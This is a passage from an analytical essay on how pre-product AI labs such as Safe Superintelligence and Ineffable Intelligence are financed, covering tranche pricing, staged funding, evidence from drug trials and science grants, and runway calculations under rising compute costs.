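Sutskever told Patel that Meta offered to acquire SSI while it was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, and that he refused. If Meta's offer was near that figure, the investors from 2024 could have made roughly six times their money in less than a year. This is the best evidence that a founder can keep a research lab going when there is an easy profit to take. It is less clear that voting control was the reason, because investors hoping for superintelligence may also have wanted to hold on. Gross, who had talked about choosing patient investors, left for Meta. Sutskever said the move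 gave Gross "a lot of near-term liquidity" and that nobody else at SSI followed him.

An investor's patience is harder to check than voting control, since every investor claims to be patient when a deal is announced. The most convincing case is a founder who can fund the lab. GeekWire lists Project Prometheus, which Amazon founder Jeff Bezos co-founded in 2025, as having raised $16.2 billion at a $38 billion valuation with no product. Bezos is one of the lead investors, and as long as he is willing to keep funding the lab, it doesn't need to persuade anyone else. Very few researchers are in that position, and even Prometheus took money from JPMorgan and BlackRock.

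### Ineffable Intelligence

Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab, is a test of how much a founder's reputation can do for a lab. Its founder, David Silver, led the teams at Google DeepMind that built AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which mastered the board game Go. Both relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Unlike most of the industry, Silver now wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience, with no human data.

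A Forbes report, published in Chinese translation by Huxiu as *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026) ("No product, no revenue: how did this AI company reach a $5.1 billion valuation?"), describes Silver's pitch to one venture firm. He talked over Zoom for half an hour, with no slides or memo, and said at the end that even a toaster could have AI in it. The investor who told Forbes about the call had looked forward to it but found it outlandish. The firm came away unconvinced, with more questions than answers.

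The story of the pitch without slides comes from someone it didn't persuade. Silver needed only enough other people to trust his reputation, and some of them had looked into him closely. Flying Fish Partners, a small Seattle firm that wrote the first check, had spent years getting to know AI researchers in London and had discussed strategy and recruiting with Silver, according to GeekWire. In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures recalls pressing Silver hard on governance, culture and long-term plans, and calls the investment "the ultimate people bet". The evidence these investors asked for was about Silver, and no experiment at the new lab could have changed it much.

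Ineffable sold its shares in two tranches. Sequoia and others put in $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. Roughly a month later the company raised $1.1 billion at $4 billion pre-money. The resulting $5.1 billion is the only valuation in Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), the announcement by Ineffable's lawyers. If the company issued no other shares in between, the figures work out like this:

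| | First tranche | Second tranche |
|---|---|---|
| New money | $11m | $1.1bn |
| Pre-money valuation | $55m | $4bn |
| Post-money valuation | $66m | $5.1bn |
| Share of the company bought | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| Share held after both tranches | 13.1% | 21.6% |
| Value of that stake at the second price | $667m | $1.1bn |

Forbes says that the share price differed more than 70-fold between the two tranches, which is the ratio of their pre-money valuations. The real difference was probably closer to 60-fold, because the $4 billion valuation also covered the shares sold in the first tranche. The average price investors paid per share implies a valuation of about $3.2 billion. The first $11 million, 1 percent of the money, bought more than a third of the investors' combined stake.

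Silver may have accepted this because a famous lead investor attracts others. According to Forbes, the lead usually helps to assemble the whole round and signals that a lab is promising to strategic investors such as Nvidia and Google, which care less about the price. Brendan Foody, who runs the AI company Mercor, called the practice a Sequoia scam, though he later added that other top firms do it too. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, called this unfair because other investors choose to pay several times more than Sequoia would. That defense is incomplete in Ineffable's case, where most of Sequoia's own money went in at the higher price, according to a person familiar with the deal who spoke to Forbes.

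Some backers do look patient. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues list the Wellcome Trust, a large British charity, and two public bodies, the British Business Bank and the Sovereign AI Fund. But Muvija M reported for Reuters that the bank invested $20 million, less than 2 percent of the round. Sequoia's partners Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that "the timeline to superintelligence is uncertain" and that this is part of what excites them. Investors write such posts partly to attract the next famous founder, so their enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat.

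Forbes also describes a less flattering reason for investors to wait quietly. Some funds missed OpenAI and Anthropic and want a chance at the next success. As long as demand for such shares stays high, they can sell theirs at a profit even if the lab's commercial prospects are poor. Such an investor can be relaxed about the research but still care a great deal about what the next buyer will think of the lab.

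So far the arrangement has given Silver what he wanted. FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* found that by November 26, 2026, seven months after announcing the round, the lab had released no paper, benchmark result or demonstration. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* puts the median date for a first public result at November 2027, mostly for technical reasons. The lab's main computing cluster started running only in June, and new environments for reinforcement learning take a year or two to mature. Silver has also promised to give everything he makes from his shares to charity, which weakens any personal reason to push up their price but doesn't reduce the lab's need for cash.

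Founder control at Ineffable is harder to assess. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to company records, Geordie Rose, an entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set up the company in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, and a month later Rose no longer had significant control of the shares. Partners from Sequoia and Lightspeed, the firms that led the round, now sit on the board. They may support all of Silver's plans, but they will hear about slow progress before outsiders do.

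### Tranches that change the price and tranches that wait for a result

Ineffable's second tranche came at a new price, and public accounts of the deal contain no mention of a research result that the lab had to deliver first. These details matter because people use "tranche" for two arrangements with nearly opposite effects on refinancing pressure.

When only the price changes, the lab has all its money within weeks. Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by the startup lawyer Louis Lehot, gives a typical case in which a lead investor buys in at a $200 million valuation and others follow three to eight weeks later at $500 million. Carta, which keeps shareholder records for startups, counted 20 such deals in six to twelve months. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* describes one at Starcloud, which wants to put data centers in space. Starcloud announced a $1.1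 billion valuation without mentioning that its lead investor had bought in at $250 million a few days earlier.

These deals can reduce the pressure to raise money. The most sought-after startups used to raise several rounds in quick succession, each at a higher price. Constant fundraising distracts founders, so lead investors found a way to merge two funding cycles into one, according to Powered by AI's *Why AI startups are selling the same equity at two different prices* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article. The founders get the higher valuation without a second year of pitching.

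A milestone tranche keeps the lab under pressure. If Fernhill's investors hold back $300 million of its $500 million until a model reaches an agreed test score, the founders need to reach that score before the first $200 million runs out. In the signal model, k, the lab's gain from looking better, becomes very large for that score and small for everything else. With price tranches, Fernhill would have the full $500 million by the second month, so a bad score in month nine would not immediately cost it any money.

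Unlike price tranches, milestones protect founders against a fall in the market. If Fernhill reaches the score, the investors owe it the $300 million even if the market for AI shares has collapsed. Investors in biotechnology often pay this way, but a lab like Ineffable would struggle to name an endpoint that both sides could write into a contract. Unconventional AI's first installment could belong in either group, depending on the conditions for releasing the rest of the round.

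### What votes and a high price can't do

Founders with a majority of the votes can refuse investors' demands, but they can't make anyone invest. After Fernhill's doubtful second round, which leaves the founders with 40 percent of the shares, ten votes a share would still give them 87 percent of the votes. They could pursue whatever research they liked until the money ran out, but their votes would not help if the investors then declined to join a third round. Voting control may even make refinancing more important to investors, because refusing to invest again is the main power they have left.

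A high valuation is a more complicated kind of protection. Suppose a lab needs $5 billion for a large training cluster and wants to sell only 10 percent of itself. The post-money valuation has to be $50 billion, since 10 percent of that is $5 billion. Subtracting the new money leaves a pre-money valuation of $45 billion. That figure is the same for every lab, but some have much further to go:

| | Valuation at an earlier round | Increase needed to sell only 10% | Stake sold if the valuation stays the same |
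|---|---|---|---|
| SSI (2025) | $32bn | 1.4 times | 13.5% |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | $12bn | 3.75 times | 29% |
| Ineffable (2026) | $5.1bn | 8.8 times | 50% |

On this measure, a high earlier valuation helps. If each company raised $5 billion at its last valuation, SSI would give up less than a seventh of its ownership, while Ineffable would give up half.

The common objection that a high valuation raises the bar for the next round is a concern about the price falling. A lab valued at $1 billion can triple in value and satisfy all its investors. If SSI's next investors thought it was worth $20 billion, it would still be one of the most valuable startups in the world, but everyone who bought shares in 2025 would have lost money on paper. The founders have to defend a price that investors based on reputation, and by the next round investors may want results.

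The two-price structure adds to this pressure. Lehot warns that investors in the next round will find the first price and ask what changed before the second. A large contract or a technical breakthrough would be a good answer. At Ineffable, the price went from $55 million to $4 billion in about a month, and the most visible change was in who was bidding.

Forbes notes that employees who join after the announcement may get options with an exercise price closer to the headline valuation than to the average. If the next round is priced lower, those options could be worth nothing.

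Ineffable is still thinking about money. In September 2026 it named six new "cofounders", five of them from AI research organisations. The sixth was Heather Gorham, a former partner at Flying Fish. Kahn reports that her LinkedIn profile describes her work as "compute, fundraising, and operations".

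## The view that staged money is useful discipline

A third view holds that staged financing is useful because investors are sometimes right to stop a lab's research. Large rounds and founder control protect the lab from these investors as well as from those who would stop it too early. Most very risky research fails, and investors would rarely fund it if they had to pay the full cost of every failure. Staged financing makes the risk affordable because they can stop after any stage. Founders who must come back for more money also have to account for what they spent, so an idea that isn't working should use up fewer chips and less of good researchers' time.

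People who hold this view can accept that fundraising puts labs under pressure. They argue that somebody has to decide when to end a failing project, and that the people running it are badly placed to make that decision.

### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose an idea costs $1 billion to try, has a 10 percent chance of working and pays $8 billion if it works. Investors who hand over the whole sum at once get back $0.8 billion on average, a loss of $0.2 billion, so they shouldn't fund it.

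Now suppose the first $0.1 billion pays for a test that all good ideas and 20 percent of bad ones pass. Out of 100 such ideas, 10 good ones and 18 bad ones pass, so investors pay the remaining $0.9 billion only 28 times. The average cost per idea drops from $1 billion to about $0.35 billion, while the average return is still $0.8 billion. Investors now gain about $0.45 billion per idea. The research is as likely to work as before, so the improvement comes entirely from not paying the remaining $0.9 billion for each of the 72 ideas that fail the test.

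The result depends heavily on how good the test is:

| | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | How often investors pay the other $0.9bn | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the money at once | no test | no test | always | −$0.20bn |
| Reliable test | 100% | 20% | 28% | +$0.45bn |
| Bad ideas learn to pass | 100% | 60% | 64% | +$0.12bn |
| Slow ideas fail | 50% | 20% | 23% | +$0.09bn |
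| Both faults | 50% | 60% | 59% | −$0.23bn |

Polishing of the kind in the signal model could produce the third row. Staging still beats paying at once in that row, and the gain disappears only when about three quarters of bad ideas pass. In the fourth row, half of the good ideas need more time than the test allows, perhaps because investors want a demo in month sixteen and the ideas need thirty months. This costs slightly more than polishing, since each good idea that investors drop would have paid $8 billion.

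When the test has both faults, investors do worse than if they had never staged the money, because they pay for the test, fund most of the bad ideas anyway and reject half of the good ones. Raising the pass mark doesn't necessarily help, because it may exclude more slow ideas along with the bad ones.

Labs that polish their results also hurt the labs that don't. An idea that passes the reliable test has a 36 percent chance of working, which makes it worth about $2 billion before the next investment. If polishing lets 60 percent of bad ideas pass, that chance falls to 16 percent and the value to about $0.35 billion. A lab with a good idea and an honest result then has to raise its next round at the lower price, because investors can't tell it from the labs that polished their results.

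### How much to give at once

Venture investors behave roughly as this reasoning implies. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors concentrated on young and high-technology companies, where outsiders know least. They checked on companies more often in industries with few tangible assets, heavy research spending and value that depended on future growth. They also kept the option to stop funding companies with little chance of going public. The data describe what investors do, and investors could be wrong about what works, but they have their own money at stake.

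A pre-product lab is an extreme case of the kind of company that the investors Gompers studied watched most closely. If it rents its chips, it has almost nothing to sell when it fails, and it spends nearly all its money on research. Discovery Loop and Ineffable each raised more than $1 billion at the start, rather than in the small, frequent rounds one would expect for such companies. Competition for famous founders probably explains much of this. Investors can also have a good reason to give more at once, because nobody may have money for the next round.

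Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, use "financing risk" for the danger that a company does everything right and still runs out of money because the market has turned. A bigger first round is the obvious protection, but it makes a failed idea harder to stop. In their model, founders like running the company and will go on spending after bad news for as long as they have cash. Investors who fund later stages in advance therefore can't withhold that money if the idea fails.

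Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the project. The table below compares the $1 billion idea with a safer one that also costs $1 billion but has a 60 percent chance of paying $2.5 billion. Both undergo the reliable test. In the last column, the market is closed half the time when the lab returns for more money, and then even an idea that passed the test gets nothing.

| | All the money at once | Staged, market always open | Staged, market shut half the time |
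|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | −$0.20bn | +$0.45bn | +$0.17bn |
| Safer project | +$0.50bn | +$0.79bn | +$0.34bn |

In a nervous market, investors in the safer project should pay for everything at the start, which earns $0.50 billion instead of $0.34 billion. Paying upfront for the long shot turns a gain into a loss, so its investors do better to fund it in stages and accept that half of the good ideas will be dropped for no good reason. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf prove that, in general, commitment costs more when early failure is likely and each experiment is expensive. They compare a coal power plant, which investors can fund in full on the first day, with a new kind of biofuel refinery that needs pilot plants first. A lab betting on an untried route to superintelligence is much more like the refinery.

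In the model, a rich investor without a binding commitment avoids the problem only if it has enough capital to cover each stage from its returns, indefinitely. Suppose an investor can pay for two stages and the market closes after the first. If no one else will fund the third stage, the second may no longer be worth paying for, even for the rich investor. The same reasoning applies to an investor with enough for three stages, or ten. Fernhill, the hypothetical lab, spends $120 million a year, so at a 10 percent return its backer would have to set aside $1.2 billion, which is much more than an investor promises by saying it is patient.

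Milestone tranches do bind investors through a bad market, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that they rarely cover more than one later financing.

### What gets funded when money is easy

Refinancing is useful discipline only if investors' decisions depend on how a lab is doing. Investors' refusals provide no information about the research when the whole market has stopped funding, and investors may fund anything when money is plentiful.

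Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested that worry on 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage money between 1985 and 2004, following them until the end of 2010. A start-up first funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile for number of deals) had about a 35 percent chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20 percent for one first funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile).

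Among companies that survived, those funded in busy quarters did better than those funded in quiet ones. If investors had simply become careless, the survivors from busy quarters should have been worse. Those that went public were worth about $54 million more on the day they did so than similar companies from quiet quarters. The median for the whole sample was $151 million. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times investors fund everything they would have funded anyway, "plus new, more radical things".

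Exciting technology might attract money and also be risky in itself. To separate this from the effect of the funding market, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money flowed into buyout funds, which purchase established companies, five to eight quarters before the start-ups were funded. Pension funds and university endowments tend to put money into buyout and venture funds together, so a surge in one brings a surge in the other that has little to do with new inventions. Start-ups funded after such surges showed the same pattern, more strongly. The method fails if whatever makes buyouts popular also makes inventions riskier two years later, which seems unlikely.

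The same investors also changed what they backed as the market warmed up. The larger successes came mainly from the most experienced investors, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only this group made money on its bolder bets, though they lacked the data to calculate its returns. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a later review by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, also argues that booms can change which companies get money, and on what terms, regardless of the opportunities available. The review is hardly an independent check, since two of its three authors wrote the original study.

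These findings support the discipline view, but mainly during booms. In a boom, staging lets investors make a small first bet on a strange idea because they trust that someone will pay for the next step if it goes well. In a slump, the same small bet leaves the idea at risk of running out of money, and the labs that most need staging are the first to lose their funding.

### Drug companies with one drug and plenty of cash

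The closest thing to a direct test of the critic's claim comes from cancer drug development. If the need to refinance pushes companies to claim progress they haven't made, the pressure should be greatest on those short of money.

A new drug goes through a small Phase I trial, mainly for safety, then a larger Phase II trial of whether it works, and then a very large Phase III trial. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002. Guedj and Scharfstein compared mature companies with young ones that had no drug on the market and usually only one or two in development, then divided the young ones by whether they had $30 million in cash.

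| | Moved to Phase II within two years | Of those, moved to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Mature companies | 45.3% (63 of 139) | 34.9% (22 of 63) |
| Young companies, little cash | 50.9% (28 of 55) | 25.0% (7 of 28) |
| Young companies, plenty of cash | 75.6% (31 of 41) | 3.2% (1 of 31) |

Young companies with plenty of cash took three quarters of their drugs into Phase II, and almost none of those drugs got any further. Tumors shrank in about 4 percent of patients in these companies' Phase II trials, compared with 12 percent in the mature companies' trials. The young companies did not appear to Guedj and Scharfstein to be taking risks for bigger payoffs, since their drugs were no more novel on average than the mature companies' drugs, and the few that reached the market sold less.

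Guedj and Scharfstein argue that managers with one drug lose their project, and perhaps their company, if they stop developing it. Managers at a large company can drop a weak drug and move on to the next. A young company short of cash has to persuade outsiders to pay for Phase II, and they may refuse. On this account, the need to raise more money limits the waste caused by founders' attachment to their idea.

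This is the best evidence against blaming refinancing, but some of it is ambiguous. Companies without money may have wanted to continue just as much but been unable to pay. The study also doesn't measure how companies presented their Phase I results, so it can't rule out that they made the results look better than they were. The cash wasn't assigned at random, and Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that companies may have raised it when share prices were high. Companies that can do that may differ in other ways. The striking figure in the last row is one drug out of 31.

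All of these companies were publicly traded. Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 drugs at private companies, partly because they thought venture capital could make a company either more or less likely to advance a weak drug. Venture investors pay in stages and can refuse to fund a weak drug. But a young venture firm needs a success to show its own backers, and a company with a drug in a later trial is easier to take public, so the firm might urge the company to advance a drug on poor evidence.

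Outside partners with money at stake didn't reliably impose discipline. More than 60 percent of the young companies' drugs were in an alliance, typically with a large pharmaceutical company that paid for some of the development in return for rights to the drug. Those drugs moved to Phase II about as often as the ones the young companies developed alone. Strategic investors in AI labs may be no stricter, particularly if the labs spend the money on the investors' own chips.

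Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable resemble the companies in the last row in that each has one main bet, a founder closely identified with it and a great deal of cash. But an AI lab can change course more easily than a drug company. If its idea fails, most of its researchers and all of its rented chips can move to another one, so its founders can drop the idea and keep the lab. Sutskever's openness to changing SSI's plan might be an example.

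### Rewarding people for passing the test

Large drug companies don't need investors' permission to run a trial, so they are useful for studying the effect of a test separately from that of refinancing. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, followed 3,802 drug projects at 42 large companies from 2006 to 2020. The share of these companies that paid managers partly for meeting research goals, such as moving a set number of drugs into the next phase, rose from 14 percent in 2000 to 69 percent in 2020. At the companies that did this, the goals determined about a quarter of managers' variable pay on average.

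After a company introduced such pay, more of its own drugs failed in Phase II relative to drugs it had licensed from others. The number of its own drugs in development also grew, by about one after four years and two after nine, compared with a median of six per company. Hal Barron, then head of research at the drug company GSK, had said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression," and managers do seem to have kept weaker drugs going.

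Companies that were already doing badly in Phase II might have introduced the bonuses in response. Da Rin and colleagues found no clear decline beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely. Most of the effect came from annual bonuses, and little came from pay that vested over several years.

The damage was limited to Phase II. When a drug enters Phase II, its own team knows far more about its prospects than anyone else does. By the time it enters Phase III, there is a large body of patient data, and people examine the drug more closely because the trial costs about $310 million, compared with about $70 million for Phase II. In terms of the earlier example, a reward for passing moved the companies from the second row of the table towards the third, but only at the stage where outsiders couldn't check.

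The young companies that Guedj and Scharfstein studied and the large ones that Da Rin studied made much the same mistake, and a shortage of money didn't cause it in either case. The large companies still give the critic some support. An investor who promises a higher price for passing a test is rewarding progression, and founders who hold most of the shares have more to gain from that reward than a manager with an annual bonus.

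### Forgiving early failure

The fourth row of the example, where slow ideas fail, needs different evidence. Gustavo Manso, an economist, worked out how to pay people who must choose between a familiar method and an untested one. He found that the best arrangement is to tolerate early failure and reward later success. This works better if the employer can promise not to dismiss someone after a bad start, even when dismissal would make sense by then.

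Suppose a team has funding for three years. Its familiar method has a 50 percent chance of producing a result each year, so the team can expect 1.5 results. A new method has a 30 percent chance of being reliable, in which case it produces a result every year, and otherwise it never produces one. If the team tries the new method for a year and returns to the familiar one if that fails, it can expect 1.6 results. But if funding ends after a first year without a result, the new method yields 0.9 results on average and the familiar one yields 1.0, because the familiar method is more likely to get the team through the first review. The team then has reason to choose the familiar method, and investors don't learn whether the new one works.

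In a laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso, people ran a simulated lemonade stand for a fixed wage, a share of all profits, or a share of the profits from the second half only. Those paid only for later profits did best. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80 percent of them ended with the stand in the best location, compared with 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those paid a share of all profits.

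Scientists' grants are a more realistic case. Most American academic biologists depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose standard grant pays for a defined project and comes up for renewal after three to five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, instead funds individual scientists and lets them change direction. Its grants typically last five years, and scientists whose grants aren't renewed get two more years of funding to wind down their work.

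In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH money. They dropped scientists with no good match in the other group and adjusted for earlier publications and funding. By their preferred estimate, HHMI's support led a scientist to publish 39 percent more papers and nearly twice as many that ranked among the most-cited 1 percent in the field.

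The HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This makes it harder to argue that HHMI merely picked people who were about to do well, since such people should have had fewer failures. They also changed topics more, which fits the idea that they were trying new things.

HHMI doesn't choose at random, however, and its judges may be good at spotting scientists who are about to branch out. It also gives generous budgets. Per dollar, its scientists published no more papers than NIH-funded ones, so some of the difference may be due to money rather than patience.

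HHMI's tolerance has limits. It ended support for about 16 percent of its scientists at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second. A scientist's achievements had little effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second. HHMI does stage its money, but it makes the first stage long and the first review easy. HHMI's scientists and the comparison group did about equally well for the first three years, and HHMI's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five, so a strict review at month twenty would have found nothing to justify the extra money.

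The geneticist Mario Capecchi's experience shows that short grants don't always stop a slow idea. In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in his application and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all the money into it anyway. He had good evidence within four years, NIH renewed the grant, and the work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. By his own account, the funding would have ended if he hadn't had the data in time. Researchers less willing to take that risk presumably followed their reviewers' advice.

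Something similar may be true of start-ups. Azoulay and colleagues cite Tian and Wang's finding that companies with more failure-tolerant venture investors went on to be more innovative. But tolerant investors may choose bolder companies in the first place, so their tolerance may not be the cause.

### What carries over to AI labs

Founders' reluctance to abandon their own idea probably carries over best to AI labs, because it has little to do with medicine. The financial value of being able to stop funding probably carries over too, but the tests for deciding whether to continue carry over less well.

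AI research lacks the set endpoints of drug trials, so a lab can usually choose which results to show. A drug company can't switch to a more flattering measure halfway through a trial without people noticing. AI also has no equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug can go on sale. Even with these checks, only 58 percent of the drugs that enter Phase III get through it, according to figures that Da Rin and colleagues cite. Most funding decisions about a lab without a product therefore resemble the decision to enter Phase II, where the team knows much more than anyone else and rewards for passing did the most harm.

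Science grants suggest that set endpoints aren't essential. HHMI's reviewers, who were eminent scientists from outside the institute, worked without them. They read a short plan and five papers that the scientist under review had chosen, then questioned the scientist in person. Investors in an AI lab could hire such a panel. But HHMI's reviewers read published work that the rest of the field had been able to criticise, and Ineffable has published nothing. Ineffable's existing investors also own shares that would rise in price if the lab passed, while HHMI's reviewers had no such stake.

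The case for staging also depends heavily on whether a cheap experiment can reveal much about an expensive one. Staging suits drug trials because small early trials eliminate most of the failures. Sutskever's claim that a new idea doesn't need the largest machine implies that AI research is similar, in which case investors could learn most of what they need for a small part of the final cost. But if some methods work only at full size, a small test will reject them, which is the situation in the fourth row of the table.

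The sums involved make it harder for investors in AI labs to tolerate failure as HHMI does. HHMI was committing almost $700 million a year to all its biomedical research and science education, and SSI raised nearly three times that in one round. An institution that supports many scientists can let some of them fail for five years. An investor with much of a fund in one lab will find that harder, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf find that commitment becomes more costly as experiments become more expensive. That favors being lenient while the experiments are small and strict before the first very large training run.

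Five years of funding upfront would give Fernhill's founders time to work on a slow idea, but their investors would lose the chance to stop them in month twenty, when it might already be clear that the idea had failed.

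## How long the money lasts, and what happens when a round fails

Money meant to last a lab five years will run out sooner if spending grows. The critic expects rising compute costs to use it up much sooner, while founders who raise very large rounds hope it will last until the research is done. Even with the same figure for how much a lab has raised, they can disagree about when it must go back to investors, because that depends heavily on how fast its spending grows.

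### Runway when spending grows

Suppose a lab has cash C, starts with a burn of b a year and raises its burn continuously at a rate g. After t years it is spending be^(gt) a year. By time T it has spent b(e^(gT) − 1)/g in total, and it runs out of money when that total reaches C. Solving for T gives the runway:

T = ln(1 + gC/b) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If burn grows 2.5 times a year, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

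Take a lab with $1 billion that spends $200 million a year. With flat burn, the money lasts five years. If burn grows 2.5 times a year, gC/b is about 4.6. The logarithm of 5.6 is 1.72, and dividing that by 0.92 gives about 1.9 years. A second billion adds only about eight months:

| Yearly growth in burn | $1bn lasts | $2bn lasts | Time the second billion adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 60 months |
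| 1.5 times | 2.7 years | 4.0 years | 15 months |
| 2.5 times | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| 3.5 times | 1.6 years | 2.1 years | 6 months |

When a lab's burn grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles about every nine months, and doubling the lab's cash never adds more time than that. Fernhill, the hypothetical lab, raised $200 million, which would last 20 months at constant burn but 12 months if burn grew that fast. With the same growth, a $1 billion round would last 28 months instead of more than eight years, so five times the money would add only 16 months.

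The founders also need results before the money runs out. If a round takes four months to arrange, the lab with $1 billion has to start talking to investors in month 18, when it has about $320 million left and is spending almost $70 million a month. If its best evidence will come from a training run that takes six months to complete and check, the run has to start around month 12. The lab therefore has about one year for research before it has to start on what it will show investors, even though its money originally looked like enough for five years.

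### How fast spending grows

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. It estimates that training costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, because chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023.

Spending by whole companies has grown at similar rates. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An older Epoch AI estimate for the final training runs of frontier models is lower, with hardware and energy costs growing by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (plausible range 2.0 to 3.1).

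Growth of 2.5 times a year is therefore a modest assumption for a lab that wants to keep up with the frontier, though not all of its costs would grow that fast. Research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, and a lab can buy more chips without expanding its staff at the same rate. If Fernhill's computing costs of $7 million a month grew 3.5 times a year while its other $3 million a month stayed flat, its $200 million would still last about 12 months, because computing would soon cost far more than everything else.

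A bigger problem with these figures is that they describe companies with customers. Anthropic buys much of its computing to serve people who pay for it. Epoch AI cites "optimistic" company projections that Anthropic would still lose $5.2 billion in 2025, before interest, tax and the declining value of assets, on revenue of $4.5 billion. A lab with no revenue would have to raise all the money it spends from investors, so it probably couldn't spend at that rate for long.

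Rising chip rental prices can also shorten a runway. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the hourly price of an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If Fernhill had to renew all its chip contracts at a similar increase on the day it raised its seed round, its burn would rise from $10 million a month to $12.7 million. The $200 million would last less than 16 months instead of 20, with no change in its research. Prices have since begun to fall, which helps labs that are about to renew but not those that signed long contracts at the peak.

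### Whether a research lab has to keep up

Sutskever replied that a lab can prove a new idea without the largest machine, which implies that SSI doesn't have to match what frontier labs spend. Epoch AI provides some evidence for this, noting that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But DeepSeek was catching up by using methods that others had already shown to work. A lab looking for a new method can't know in advance which experiments it needs.

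Experiments are also a large part of the bill. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when preparing to go public. At all three, final training runs took a minority of their research and development compute. At OpenAI, the rest went to work such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A lab that never trains a giant model therefore avoids less than half of a typical research bill, although some of those experiments were presumably preparation for the giant model.

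Halving a lab's starting burn extends its runway by eight months, the same as doubling its cash, because the two matter only as a ratio in the runway formula. Slowing the growth of burn helps more. Reducing that growth from 2.5 to 1.5 times a year adds ten months, and stopping it altogether adds more than three years. A lab that can do its research on a constant budget does have the freedom that the founders describe.

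A constant budget still buys more compute each year as chips improve. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year and rental prices follow, the lab will have 3.3 times as much compute after three years. On current trends, the largest training runs will by then use 125 times as much as today's. That gap matters little if investors can see the lab's idea working at small scale, but a great deal if the idea has to beat the best existing models before anyone believes in it.

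SSI itself plans to grow. Its July 2026 deal with Nvidia should increase its computing power about tenfold, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) ("Nvidia invests in SSI, the AI lab of OpenAI co-founder Sutskever"). Discovery Loop also has to choose between staying small and growing, but over a longer period. If it burned a steady $9 million a month, its money would last until 2038, the date FutureSearch gives for the lab's first frontier model. If its burn started at that rate and grew 2.5 times a year, the money would run out by the middle of 2029.

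### When the investor also supplies the chips

A lab can raise money from the company that sells it computing. Suppose Fernhill has $80 million left when a chipmaker pays $500 million for a fifth of the lab. As part of the deal, Fernhill agrees to rent the chipmaker's chips for three years at $20 million a month. Its other costs are $3 million a month, so the $580 million lasts 25 months.

By then, the chipmaker has received its $500 million back as rent. Some of that covered the cost of making and running the chips, but the chipmaker still owns its shares in Fernhill. Fernhill has no cash left and owes about $220 million for the remaining 11 months. Without the rental agreement, it could have gone back to spending $10 million a month and lasted nearly five years.

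A three-year compute deal postpones a lab's next funding round but makes it harder to avoid. The lab can't cut its largest cost when investors hesitate, as it could if it rented month by month. It has also agreed to the kind of growth in burn that shortens a runway most.

These deals can help a lab get chips, which can be scarce at any price. SemiAnalysis found that short-notice rental capacity for every type of chip had sold out in early 2026. A chipmaker could also be a more patient investor than a venture fund, at least while the lab keeps renting chips. But other investors learn less from the price a chipmaker pays, because it is partly buying a customer.

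Cloud companies make similar arrangements. Alphabet joined SSI's 2025 round, and Google signed a large contract to supply the lab with Google's AI chips, IT之家 reported. The suppliers' cash is also limited. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter. If these companies have to borrow more to build their own data centers, they may have less to invest in other people's labs.

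### Thinking Machines Lab's missing round

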